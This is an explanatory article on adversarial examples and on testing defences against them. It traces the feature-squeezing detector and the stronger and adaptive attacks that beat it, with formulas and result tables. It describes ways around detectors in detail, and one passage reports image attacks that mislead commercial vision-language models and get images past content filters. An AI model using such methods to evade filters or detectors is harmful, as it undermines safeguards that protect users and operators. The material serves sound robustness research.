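# Testing adversarial-example defences against the strongest attacks that keep inputs visually similar

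## Adversarial examples, attack strength and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, the attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier that had correctly labelled it "panda" now labels it "gibbon". Interest grew sharply after Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that deep neural networks fail in this way, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the problem to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by altering a few words of an email while leaving it readable.

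Many proposed defences leave the classifier unchanged and act on its input. An input transformation alters every image before classification, for instance by compressing or smoothing it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. A purifier is an input transformation that uses a generative model or an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it) to rebuild a clean version. A detector accepts or rejects the image. Researchers mostly judge such defences by attacking them, so a weak attack can make a poor defence look effective.

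Adversarial examples had little practical consequence for about a decade, but that has changed with vision-language models, which read images as well as text and which people now ask to check facts or compare products. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard attacks computed on public image models also worked on commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make a model misidentify a person or to get an image past a content filter, success rates across six models ranged from 22% to 100%. The attacks needed no jailbreak, because the models were answering normally about an image they had misinterpreted, and a person looking at the same image had no sign that anything was wrong.

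### Distances and budgets

A classifier gives an image $x$ the label $g(x)$, and an attacker alters the image to $x'$. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) state the two usual goals in *Feature Squeezing*. An untargeted attack requires any wrong label, so $g(x') \neq g(x)$. A targeted attack requires $g(x') = t$ for a class $t$ that the attacker chose in advance. Both must also keep $\Delta(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $\Delta$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Targeted attacks are harder, and the added difficulty depends on the target, so papers usually specify whether $t$ is a random wrong class, the next class in the list, or the class with the lowest score.

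Four distances turn up again and again. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed. $L_1$ adds up the sizes of all the changes. $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose a grey image has only four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare two ways of altering it:

| Change to the four pixels | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
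|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, +0.1, 0, −0.2) | 2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| (+0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

The first change is smaller by $L_0$ and $L_1$, and the second is smaller by $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. A budget is therefore meaningful only if the distance is specified. All four distances approximate what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the distances in use is perfect.

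Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255, so an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031 lets each pixel change by about eight brightness levels. Most papers use three datasets, whose images differ a lot in size: MNIST has handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. On MNIST, an attacker who uses all of an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on all 784 pixels reaches an $L_2$ distance of 8.4. Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack needed an average distance of only 1.76 to make a classifier label an MNIST digit as a randomly chosen other digit, and 0.33 for the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10.

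### The attacks

Training a neural network means computing a loss $J$, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong, and adjusting the network's weights to bring it down. An attacker uses the same machinery on the pixels. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and from it the attacker can read off which way to push. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

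$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(g(x), y))$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the full $\epsilon$. The targeted version puts the target label into the loss and subtracts the step. They attributed the success of such a crude method to networks being too linear. If a class score were exactly linear in the pixels, with weights $w_i$, the step would shift it by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the $|w_i|$, and over thousands of pixels many invisible changes would add up to a large change in the score. One of the networks they attacked misclassified 89.4% of the examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

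Networks are not exactly linear, though, and one straight step often misses. When Carlini and Wagner aimed FGSM at random target classes, it hit the target for 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, even though they searched over $\epsilon$. The iterated version, I-FGSM (some papers call it the basic iterative method, BIM), managed 100%, 100% and 99%. It takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

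$$x'_{m+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x'_m + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(g(x'_m), y))\big)$$

The clipping brings any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back within that limit. Xu and colleagues describe projected gradient descent (PGD) as the same attack with random starting points. The random start matters because a search that only climbs can get stuck on a small local peak, and starting elsewhere may lead to a higher one.

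Carlini and Wagner's attack works differently. It has no fixed budget. It looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises the sum of two terms,

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\big)$$

where the $Z$ values are logits, the raw class scores that the network's last step (the softmax) converts into probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the target class trails the best of the others, and the constant $\kappa$, the confidence margin, decides when the attack may stop caring about that.

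Suppose the correct class, cat, has a logit of 6 and the target class, dog, has a logit of 5. Then $f = 1$, and the optimiser raises dog's logit and lowers cat's. Once dog overtakes cat, the inner difference turns negative, and if $\kappa = 0$ the outer maximum holds $f$ at zero. Only the distance term still varies, so the optimiser shrinks the change to the input until dog barely leads. With $\kappa = 10$, however, $f$ keeps falling until dog leads by 10, which after the softmax makes dog about 22,000 times as probable as the next most probable class.

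The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too low, the input stays in its original class, and if it is too high, the attack succeeds with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest value that works. When comparing loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 optimisation steps. The best of the seven choices of $f$ they tried found changes about a third the size of those found with the worst, which was the ordinary training loss that earlier attacks had typically used.

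Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added one more term. Their elastic-net attack minimises

$$c \cdot f(x') + \beta\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2$$

with the same $f$, so that $\beta = 0$ gives back the Carlini–Wagner objective. The $L_1$ penalty favours changes that sit in few pixels. The algorithm shows why: after each gradient step it resets every pixel whose change is smaller than $\beta$ to its original value, and it shrinks all larger changes by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, a proposed change of 0.006 disappears and one of 0.05 becomes 0.04. What remains is a sparser pattern with some strongly altered pixels, and these patterns travel well between models. On MNIST, examples that Chen and colleagues made on an undefended network fooled a defended one nearly 99% of the time.

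### Smallest change or most confident error

These attacks answer two different questions. One asks for the smallest change that alters the label:

$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad g(x') \neq g(x)$$

The other fixes a budget $d_{\max}$ and asks for the most confident mistake inside it, where $f_k$ is now the score of the correct class $k$ and $f_l$ the score of any other:

$$\max_{x'} \Big(\max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x')\Big) \quad \text{such that} \quad d(x, x') \leq d_{\max}$$

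A solution to the first problem has to lie right at the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another. If it lay any deeper in the wrong region, the attacker could move it back towards the original image and keep the wrong label with a smaller change. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning (2019)*, a review, points out that at $\kappa = 0$ any further slight disturbance may restore the correct label. Compression, smoothing and rounding are all slight disturbances, so a defence built from them can look excellent just because the examples it is tested on are fragile.

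Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who wanted to understand how sensitive networks are, for which the smallest change is the right measure. An attacker who may change an image by a certain amount has no reason to change it less, so a security tester should assume the most confident error that this budget allows. The tester should then raise the budget step by step and plot accuracy against it.

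In one of their own experiments, they attacked the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub, which recognises 28 kinds of household object. They gave it a simple defence that rejects any image whose internal features lie far from those of the training images. The defence helped only against small changes, so a test at a single mild setting would have missed its weakness. With larger changes, the altered image's features became indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the picture still looked nothing like the target object.

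I-FGSM and PGD belong to the second kind of attack, since they raise the loss as far as they can within $\epsilon$. The Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD belong to the first kind at $\kappa = 0$. Raising $\kappa$ moves them towards the second, although they still search for the smallest change that achieves the margin. To measure how the margin affects transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, where it levelled off near 100%.

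### What makes an attack strong

Xu and colleagues use "strength" to mean only the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. A fuller definition also includes the confidence margin, $\kappa$, and the search effort, meaning the number of steps, restarts and gradient samples the attacker uses. A larger budget or margin generally makes the change easier to see, as Sharma and Chen (2018) say of $\kappa$ in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. More search effort only takes more computing time. Within a budget of 0.03, a thousand steps can move the image no further from the original than ten steps can, so there is seldom a good reason to test with only a few.

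An attack's settings can decide the outcome of a test. Sharma and Chen's I-FGSM took ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$, so a pixel reaches the edge of its budget only if all ten steps push it the same way. CleverHans, a software library that many researchers use to run attacks, lets users adjust five settings for the Carlini–Wagner attack alone, according to its *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016): the confidence, the step size, the number of binary-search rounds, the number of iterations in each round and the starting value of $c$. These settings affect how hard the defence is tested, even when the tester leaves them at their defaults.

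Sharma and Chen raised $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ but did not adapt the attack's objective to the defence, so the loss has no term for the detector they were trying to evade. An adapted attack could add a term for the detector's score. It could also replace non-differentiable steps in the defence with smooth approximations (BPDA), or average gradients over many random draws if the defence is randomised (EOT).

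Increasing an attack's settings sometimes achieves nothing, as defensive distillation shows. This defence trains a network to imitate the output probabilities of another network, and divides the logits by a "temperature" $T$ during training but not at test time. The test-time logits are therefore roughly $T$ times larger than normal, the softmax gives the winning class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. FGSM then has no direction to follow, however large $\epsilon$ is. The defence cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner used a loss computed directly from the logits and found adversarial examples for 100% of images, and the average $L_2$ distance on MNIST rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. When a defence hides or scrambles the gradients without removing the adversarial examples, the effect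 is called gradient masking.

Distillation also shows that the strength of an attack at a given $\kappa$ depends on the network. The average size of the logit vector was 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one, so a lead of 10 is very large on the first but tiny on the second. Even when Carlini and Wagner computed their examples on an ordinary network and then tried them on a distilled one, they needed $\kappa = 40$ for full success, twice the value that was enough between two ordinary networks. To find out whether a test at $\kappa = 10$ is harsh or mild, one has to raise $\kappa$ and see how the results change.

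### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its trained weights. A grey-box attacker knows the kind of model but not its weights, and a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs. Restricting access gives only limited protection, because an attacker can train or download a similar model, attack that one and use the resulting inputs against the target.

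Whether an attack is static or adaptive is separate from how much access the attacker has, though the two are easily confused. A static attack ignores the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned with the defence in mind. An attack that uses white-box access to the classifier is still static if it ignores a detector placed in front of that classifier. Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing mainly in this way, with eleven attacks that took no account of the defence. Raising $\kappa$ until the detector fails falls between static and adaptive, because the attacker ignores the detector when making each example and uses its output only to choose $\kappa$.

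Static tests can mislead badly, as one did in 2013, before deep learning took over. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files on a nonlinear classifier, and only 0.025% of the files in their most aggressive attack evaded it. They had no rigorous explanation but suspected that the nonlinearity itself made the classifier robust. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack was good enough only for linear classifiers. An attack that followed the gradient of nonlinear classifiers evaded them with little difficulty, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

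A successful attack shows that a defence can fail, and if the attack was an ordinary one with its settings turned up, the defence fails even against someone who has not studied it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the defence works, because the attack may have been poor.

### Success rates and false alarms

For a classifier on its own, the attack success rate is the share of attacked images that it misclassifies (for a targeted attack, the share that it assigns to the target). With a detector in front, an attack succeeds only if the detector also accepts the image. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images, the classifier gets 90 of them wrong and the detector rejects 70 of those 90. The detection rate on the misclassified images is 78%, and the attack success rate is 20% because the other 20 misclassified images are accepted.

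A detection rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate, the share of legitimate images that the detector wrongly rejects, because a detector that rejects every image would catch every attack. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds to reject about 5% of legitimate images. Sharma and Chen kept those thresholds, so their results apply to the same detector.

For defences that try to recover the right label, papers more often report robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The model's accuracy on unmodified images limits its robust accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network classified about 80% of unmodified images correctly, so its robust accuracy could not have exceeded about 80%, and an untargeted attack would have succeeded on the other 20% without changing them.

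Carlini and Wagner average the size of the change over successful examples only, as do Sharma and Chen. A weak attack that succeeds on a few easy images can therefore have a smaller average change than a strong attack that succeeds on every image.

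## Feature squeezing and the first attack written for it

An image file holds more detail than people need to recognise what it shows. Handwritten digits, for instance, are as legible in pure black and white as in 256 shades of grey. Xu and colleagues argue that this extra detail gives attackers more opportunity to create adversarial examples. Their defence, feature squeezing, removes some of it by mapping many slightly different images onto one simpler image, then checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Squeezing should leave the label of a legitimate image unchanged but remove the wrong label from an adversarial example.

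### How the detector works

The simplest squeezer reduces the bit depth, the number of bits that encode each pixel. To keep $i$ bits, it multiplies the pixel's value (between 0 and 1) by $2^i - 1$, rounds to a whole number and divides by $2^i - 1$. With four bits the multiplier is 15, so a pixel at 0.40 becomes 6 and then 0.40 again. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.43, the product is 6.45, which also rounds to 6, and the change disappears. Raising it to 0.45 gives 6.75, which rounds to 7, and the pixel comes out at 0.47. Rounding therefore erases small changes but can enlarge slightly bigger ones.

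With a single bit, the filter turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every pixel above it white. This suits MNIST, where most pixels are already close to 0 or 1. A black background pixel has to rise by half the full range before the filter turns it white, so FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$ barely affects the filtered image. In the first version of their paper, from April 2017, Xu and colleagues found that this filter alone raised a classifier's accuracy on these FGSM examples from 10.74% to 94.44%.

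The 2 by 2 median filter takes a pixel and its neighbours above, to the left and diagonally between them, and replaces the pixel with the larger of the two middle values. If an attacker turns one pixel in a black area white, the window holds three zeros and a one, and the filter returns zero. The filter removes large changes to a few pixels, so it complements bit-depth reduction, which removes small changes to many. For colour images, Xu and colleagues add non-local means, a filter that searches a wider area for patches similar to a given patch and replaces the patch with their weighted average. This cancels noise while keeping the edges of objects.

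They advise against simply feeding the squeezed image to the classifier and trusting the answer. An attacker who knows about the one-bit filter could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see plain grey, while the filter would turn the image into any black-and-white picture the attacker liked. The detector avoids this by comparing. It runs the classifier on the original image $x$ and on each squeezed copy $x^{(j)}$, and measures how far apart the resulting lists of class probabilities $p$ are:

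$$s(x) = \max_j \big\| p(x) - p(x^{(j)}) \big\|_1$$

Suppose the classifier gives the original image 90% for "4" and 10% for "1", and gives the squeezed copy 20% and 80%. The probabilities differ by 0.7 for each class, so the score is 1.4 out of a possible 2. The detector takes the maximum score over the squeezers, so one score above the threshold is enough to reject the image. If the maximum stays below the threshold, the system returns the prediction for the original image. This avoids the accuracy lost by classifying squeezed images. The 2 by 2 median filter alone lowers accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%.

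Choosing the threshold requires no adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues score a set of legitimate images and set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the scores exceed it. For the best combinations of squeezers, the thresholds were 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.1402 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 on ImageNet. On new legitimate images, the false positive rates were 3.98%, 4.93% and 8.33% respectively, so the ImageNet rate was well above the 5% target.

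The three thresholds differ greatly in how much change they allow. Half the score is the share of probability that moves between classes when the input is squeezed. The detector flags an MNIST image when about 0.15% of the probability moves, but a CIFAR-10 image only when more than 57% does. The CIFAR-10 threshold is this high because squeezing often changes the classifier's predictions on ordinary colour photographs. An attacker on CIFAR-10 can therefore let squeezing change the predictions far more without being detected.

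Researchers still use feature squeezing as a baseline, though not always in its full form. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares a new detector with a version that uses only the 2 by 2 median filter and a threshold set for a 20% false positive rate, four times the rate that feature squeezing's inventors aimed for.

### Eleven attacks that ignored the detector

The main test in the published version of the paper used eleven static attacks. Three were untargeted: FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, which searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. The other eight came from running four targeted attacks against two targets each, the next class in the list and the class the classifier considered least likely. The four were JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels one after another, and the $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Each attack started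 from the first 100 images that the classifier got right. Xu and colleagues used half the data to set the threshold, so each detection rate below is based on roughly fifty images or fewer. The results don't include DeepFool on MNIST or JSMA on ImageNet.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
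| Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$ (next / least likely) | 100% / 100% | 98.1% / 100% | 97.9% / 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 91.5% / 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_0$ | 91.1% / 93.8% | 98.1% / 100% | 98.2% / 100% |
| JSMA | 100% / 100% | 83.7% / 88.5% | – |
| All successful examples | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Combining squeezers helped on MNIST. The $L_0$ attack turns a few pixels from fully black to fully white, and one-bit rounding does not change these pixels. When the target was the next class, the one-bit detector caught only 55.6% of the attack's examples, the median filter caught 82.2%, and the two together caught 91.1%.

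On CIFAR-10, the detector did worst against FGSM and BIM, the attacks in the first two rows and two of the earlier and simpler methods in the set. FGSM made the classifier fail on 85% of images, and the detector missed about four fifths of those, so FGSM's success rate against the whole system was roughly 67%. It takes 0.02 seconds per image. The same calculation gives BIM a success rate of about 41%. Six of the eleven attacks are versions of Carlini–Wagner, and the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from each, which raises the overall detection rate to 84.5%. The simple average over the other five attacks is 65%.

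The attacks were also mild. On CIFAR-10, FGSM changed each pixel by about four of the 255 brightness levels and BIM by about two. On ImageNet, FGSM changed each pixel by two levels and BIM by one.

Xu and colleagues call the result surprising. They suspect that FGSM and BIM make larger perturbations than the more advanced attacks, while the squeezers are best at removing small ones. Their measurements support this for FGSM, whose changes to CIFAR-10 images had an average $L_2$ size of 0.863, against 0.446 and 0.527 for the two $L_\infty$ versions of Carlini–Wagner. But size cannot be the whole explanation. BIM's changes were smaller than Carlini–Wagner's in both $L_2$, where they averaged 0.368, and $L_\infty$, yet the detector missed 45% of BIM's examples and almost none of Carlini–Wagner's.

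BIM uses its whole perturbation budget to raise the loss, whereas Carlini–Wagner stops once it reaches its margin, and that difference may matter more. The confidence figures only partly support this. On ImageNet the classifier was 99.7% confident in its errors on BIM examples and 90% or 81% confident on the $L_\infty$ Carlini–Wagner ones, but on CIFAR-10 the order was reversed.

In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (May 2017), Xu, Evans and Qi reported that a 2 by 2 median filter cut the success of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks from nearly 100% to below 6%. They remarked that such a simple defence works partly because the attacks change the input as little as possible. However, they did not test attacks set to make larger changes, and kept Carlini and Wagner's default settings except for cutting the $L_2$ attack's iterations from 10,000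 to 1,000. They also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, saying that adapting to the full detector "appears to be non-trivial".

### An attack with the detector in its objective

A Berkeley group that included Nicholas Carlini wrote an attack on feature squeezing within weeks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tests whether several weak defences add up to a strong one, and feature squeezing is its first case. The attack is white-box, adaptive and untargeted, and builds on Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ method. The group drew 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept those that the classifier got right.

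They first attacked each squeezer alone. The median filter was easy to attack because gradients pass through it, so they added it to the network as an extra layer and ran the usual attack. Rounding is harder because a tiny change to a pixel normally leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the optimiser no direction to follow.

He et al. avoided this problem by leaving the rounding out of the search. The optimiser works on the plain network, and after every step the attack rounds the current image and saves it as a candidate if the network still misclassifies it. The attack then restarts from several random perturbations of the original image to explore different paths, and keeps the candidate with the smallest change. They rely, in their words, on the optimiser "stumbling across" images that survive rounding. BPDA is more systematic, since it keeps the rounding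 in the forward pass and replaces it only when computing gradients.

For the complete detector, they added its score to the objective. In outline, the attack minimises

$$\ell(x') + \lambda\, \Delta(x, x') + \mu\, s(x')$$

where $\ell$ is large as long as the classifier is right, $\Delta$ is the distance from the original image, $s$ is the detector's score, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. Only two branches of the detector supply gradients for the score, the one for the original image and the one for the smoothed copy. The rounded copy enters when the attack tests a candidate on the real system and throws it away if the full score exceeds the threshold. All this took up to three minutes per example.

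The attack found an adversarial example for every image under each of the defences in this table, so they differ only in the average $L_2$ change it needed:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Bit depth only (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 by 2 median filter only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, in the detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing added almost no protection. On MNIST, larger windows even helped the attacker. With a 5 by 5 filter, the average change needed to fool the classifier fell to 0.612, less than half of what the undefended classifier required. Bit-depth reduction forced larger changes, but on MNIST nearly all of the effect came from the lowest bit depth. At two bits the average was 1.69, and from three bits upwards it was about the same as with no defence.

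Joining the two squeezers in the detector raised the distortion an attack needed on MNIST by 23% over rounding alone, but lowered it by 36% on CIFAR-10. He et al. explain that the attacker no longer has to fool the strongest component completely. The detector compares the probabilities for the squeezed and unsqueezed images, and the system takes its answer from the unsqueezed one. Suppose the unsqueezed image gets 55% for the wrong class and 45% for the right one, while the rounded copy gets 42% and 58%. Rounding has restored the correct label, so an attack on the rounding filter alone would have failed. But the probabilities differ by only 0.26 in total, so the detector accepts the image and the system returns the wrong label. The successful CIFAR-10 adversarial examples had an average score of 0.168, which is less suspicious than the 0.225 average for untouched photographs.

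How noticeable the changes were differs between the two datasets. An $L_2$ distance of 0.601, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than three brightness levels. It is also smaller than the average FGSM change in the defenders' own test. On MNIST, a distance of 4.76 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by 0.17, or 43 brightness levels. He et al. call both distances small, but this is debatable for MNIST, and the defenders disputed it.

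### The defenders' reply

Feature squeezing changed after the April version. He and colleagues had used that version's threshold of 0.3076, which gave the best accuracy for detecting FGSM examples with one squeezer. The published MNIST detector had a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter, and protected a different, more accurate classifier. Leaving the rounded copy's label correct no longer gets an attack past the detector, because the two sets of probabilities have to be almost identical.

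Xu and colleagues obtained the attack's code from He's group, set its target to 0.0029 and ran it on the same 100 MNIST images they used in their other tests. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of the images, while the targeted versions succeeded on 44% for the next class and 24% for the least likely class. Each attempt took about 20 seconds, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack.

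A success rate of 68% would still be enough to discredit most detectors. The defenders mainly objected that even this figure measures nothing useful, because the attack may change any pixel by any amount, and unlimited changes can always force an error by making the image unrecognisable. In the successful examples, the most heavily altered pixel changed by 0.79 to 0.89 of the full range on average. The defenders therefore clipped the changes to various values of $\epsilon$ and measured the success rate again. At 0.3, the limit that many papers treat as reasonable for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of images and the targeted ones on none.

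The objection has force, but the 1% is weaker evidence than it looks. An attack that minimises $L_2$ distance can make very large changes wherever they help most, and it loses much of its effect when those changes are clipped. An attacker who knew of the limit would search within it from the start, as PGD does. These results show how well one attack works after clipping, and the best attack within 0.3 might do better.

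On the other hand, the one-bit filter gives the defender an advantage here. If no pixel can change by more than 0.3, only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the cutoff at 0.5, and an MNIST digit has few of those. The filtered copy therefore stays nearly the same and the classifier still labels it correctly, so any confident error on the unfiltered image produces a high score. The attack had to move some pixels by most of the range because smaller changes would not alter the filter's output.

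That advantage is specific to MNIST, however. Colour photographs have pixels at every brightness, and the five-bit filter in the CIFAR-10 detector has steps only 0.03 wide. The defenders did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they had no version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack's software. The stricter threshold would not have helped them there either. Their final CIFAR-10 threshold, 1.1402, is nearly four times as lenient as the one that He and colleagues had beaten, although the new detector also has an extra squeezer and protects a different classifier.

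Their other countermeasure was randomness. The attack has to know exactly what the squeezer will do, so Xu and colleagues drew the cutoff of the one-bit filter from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625. Then they took the attacker's side and searched for examples that work with cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once, a rough relative of EOT. These are the success rates on MNIST, with the spread over ten runs where the filter is random:

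| Filter and attack | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff, no limit on changes | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed cutoff, changes clipped to 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random cutoff, same attack, no limit | 17.0 ± 2.4% | 16.2 ± 2.6% | 7.6 ± 2.2% |
| Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs, no limit | 46.5 ± 2.1% | 34.5 ± 3.5% | 28.5 ± 2.1% |

Randomising the filter's cutoff made the attack succeed less often, but an attack that planned for just three cutoffs recovered most of the loss. When targeting the least likely class, it succeeded slightly more often than the original attack had against the fixed filter. It also changed the images more, with the average $L_2$ distance rising from 2.80 to 3.63 for untargeted examples and from 4.67 to 5.76 for least-likely ones. Xu and colleagues describe many of the resulting images as unrecognisable or suspicious-looking.

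### The position at the end of 2017

On CIFAR-10, the attackers had beaten a version of the detector on every image, with changes too small to notice, and nobody had answered that result. On MNIST, the defenders could fairly say that a stricter threshold had made the attack less reliable, and that its successes involved changes anyone would notice. But they had not shown that an attack designed for a limit of 0.3 would fail. In a late-2017 poster, Xu and colleagues conceded that feature squeezing is "not immune" to adaptive attackers but maintained that it substantially changes the challenge they face. In their conference talk, they said that it gives the defence an advantage in the arms race, which is a stronger claim than results on one unusually favourable dataset can support.

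He and colleagues also became more cautious. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that combining weak defences "does not significantly improve" robustness. In the published version, they say only that it does not automatically do so, and that someone may still find a combination that works. They had also broken an ensemble of specialised classifiers and a set of three unrelated detectors, so their doubts about combinations did not depend on feature squeezing alone.

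By then, both sides were arguing about an attack that needs the detector's details, several restarts and a lot of computing time. The poor results against FGSM and BIM had suggested that a less demanding attack might work: ignore the detector and turn up the settings of ordinary iterative attacks. Sharma and Chen did this a few months later by raising $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$.

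## Feature squeezing under stronger settings of ordinary attacks

Sharma and Chen raised κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD, raised ε in I-FGSM, and ran the resulting images through the feature-squeezing detector. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. At the highest settings, nearly all the Carlini–Wagner and EAD images got past it on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Whether those images still count as fair adversarial examples is less clear and depends on the dataset.

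### The experiment

Sharma and Chen drew 100 random test images from each dataset and reused the classifiers, squeezers and thresholds of the published detector. As in the defenders' test, they ran each attack with three goals: any wrong class, the next class or the least likely class. For Carlini–Wagner and EAD, they raised κ from the defenders' setting of 10 up to 40 on MNIST and 70 on CIFAR-10. For I-FGSM, they raised ε from the defenders' settings (0.3 on MNIST, 0.008 on CIFAR-10) and reported the lowest ε that gave the highest success rate. They used an ordinary amount of search, with ten steps for I-FGSM and nine rounds of binary search, each with 1,000 steps, for Carlini–Wagner and EAD.

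When testing their defence, Xu and colleagues adjusted the attacks to produce high-confidence errors, because the detector would easily have rejected low-confidence ones. But they tested each attack at only one setting, so they could not tell whether detection would still work at stronger settings.

The success rates below count only errors that the detector accepted. The three distances are averages for the untargeted attack.

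| MNIST | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.1 | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 20 | 15% | 10% | 24% | 27.2 | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 64% | 67% | 91% | 34.3 | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 40 | 87% | 97% | 100% | 42.0 | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 24% | 7% | 7% | 11.4 | 2.29 | 0.88 |
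| EAD, κ = 20 | 80% | 65% | 78% | 15.3 | 2.77 | 0.92 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 95% | 97% | 93% | 20.2 | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| EAD, κ = 40 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 26.5 | 3.80 | 0.97 |
| I-FGSM, best ε | 100% | 78% | 67% | 196.0 | 10.17 | 0.90 |

| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 10.5 | 0.27 | 0.033 |
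| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 28.8 | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 59.3 | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 120.2 | 2.83 | 0.243 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 6.4 | 0.38 | 0.079 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 78% | 51% | 23% | 18.9 | 0.88 | 0.146 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 94% | 96% | 90% | 42.4 | 1.55 | 0.206 |
| EAD, κ = 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.1 | 2.67 | 0.317 |
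| I-FGSM, best ε | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.2 | 1.83 | 0.070 |

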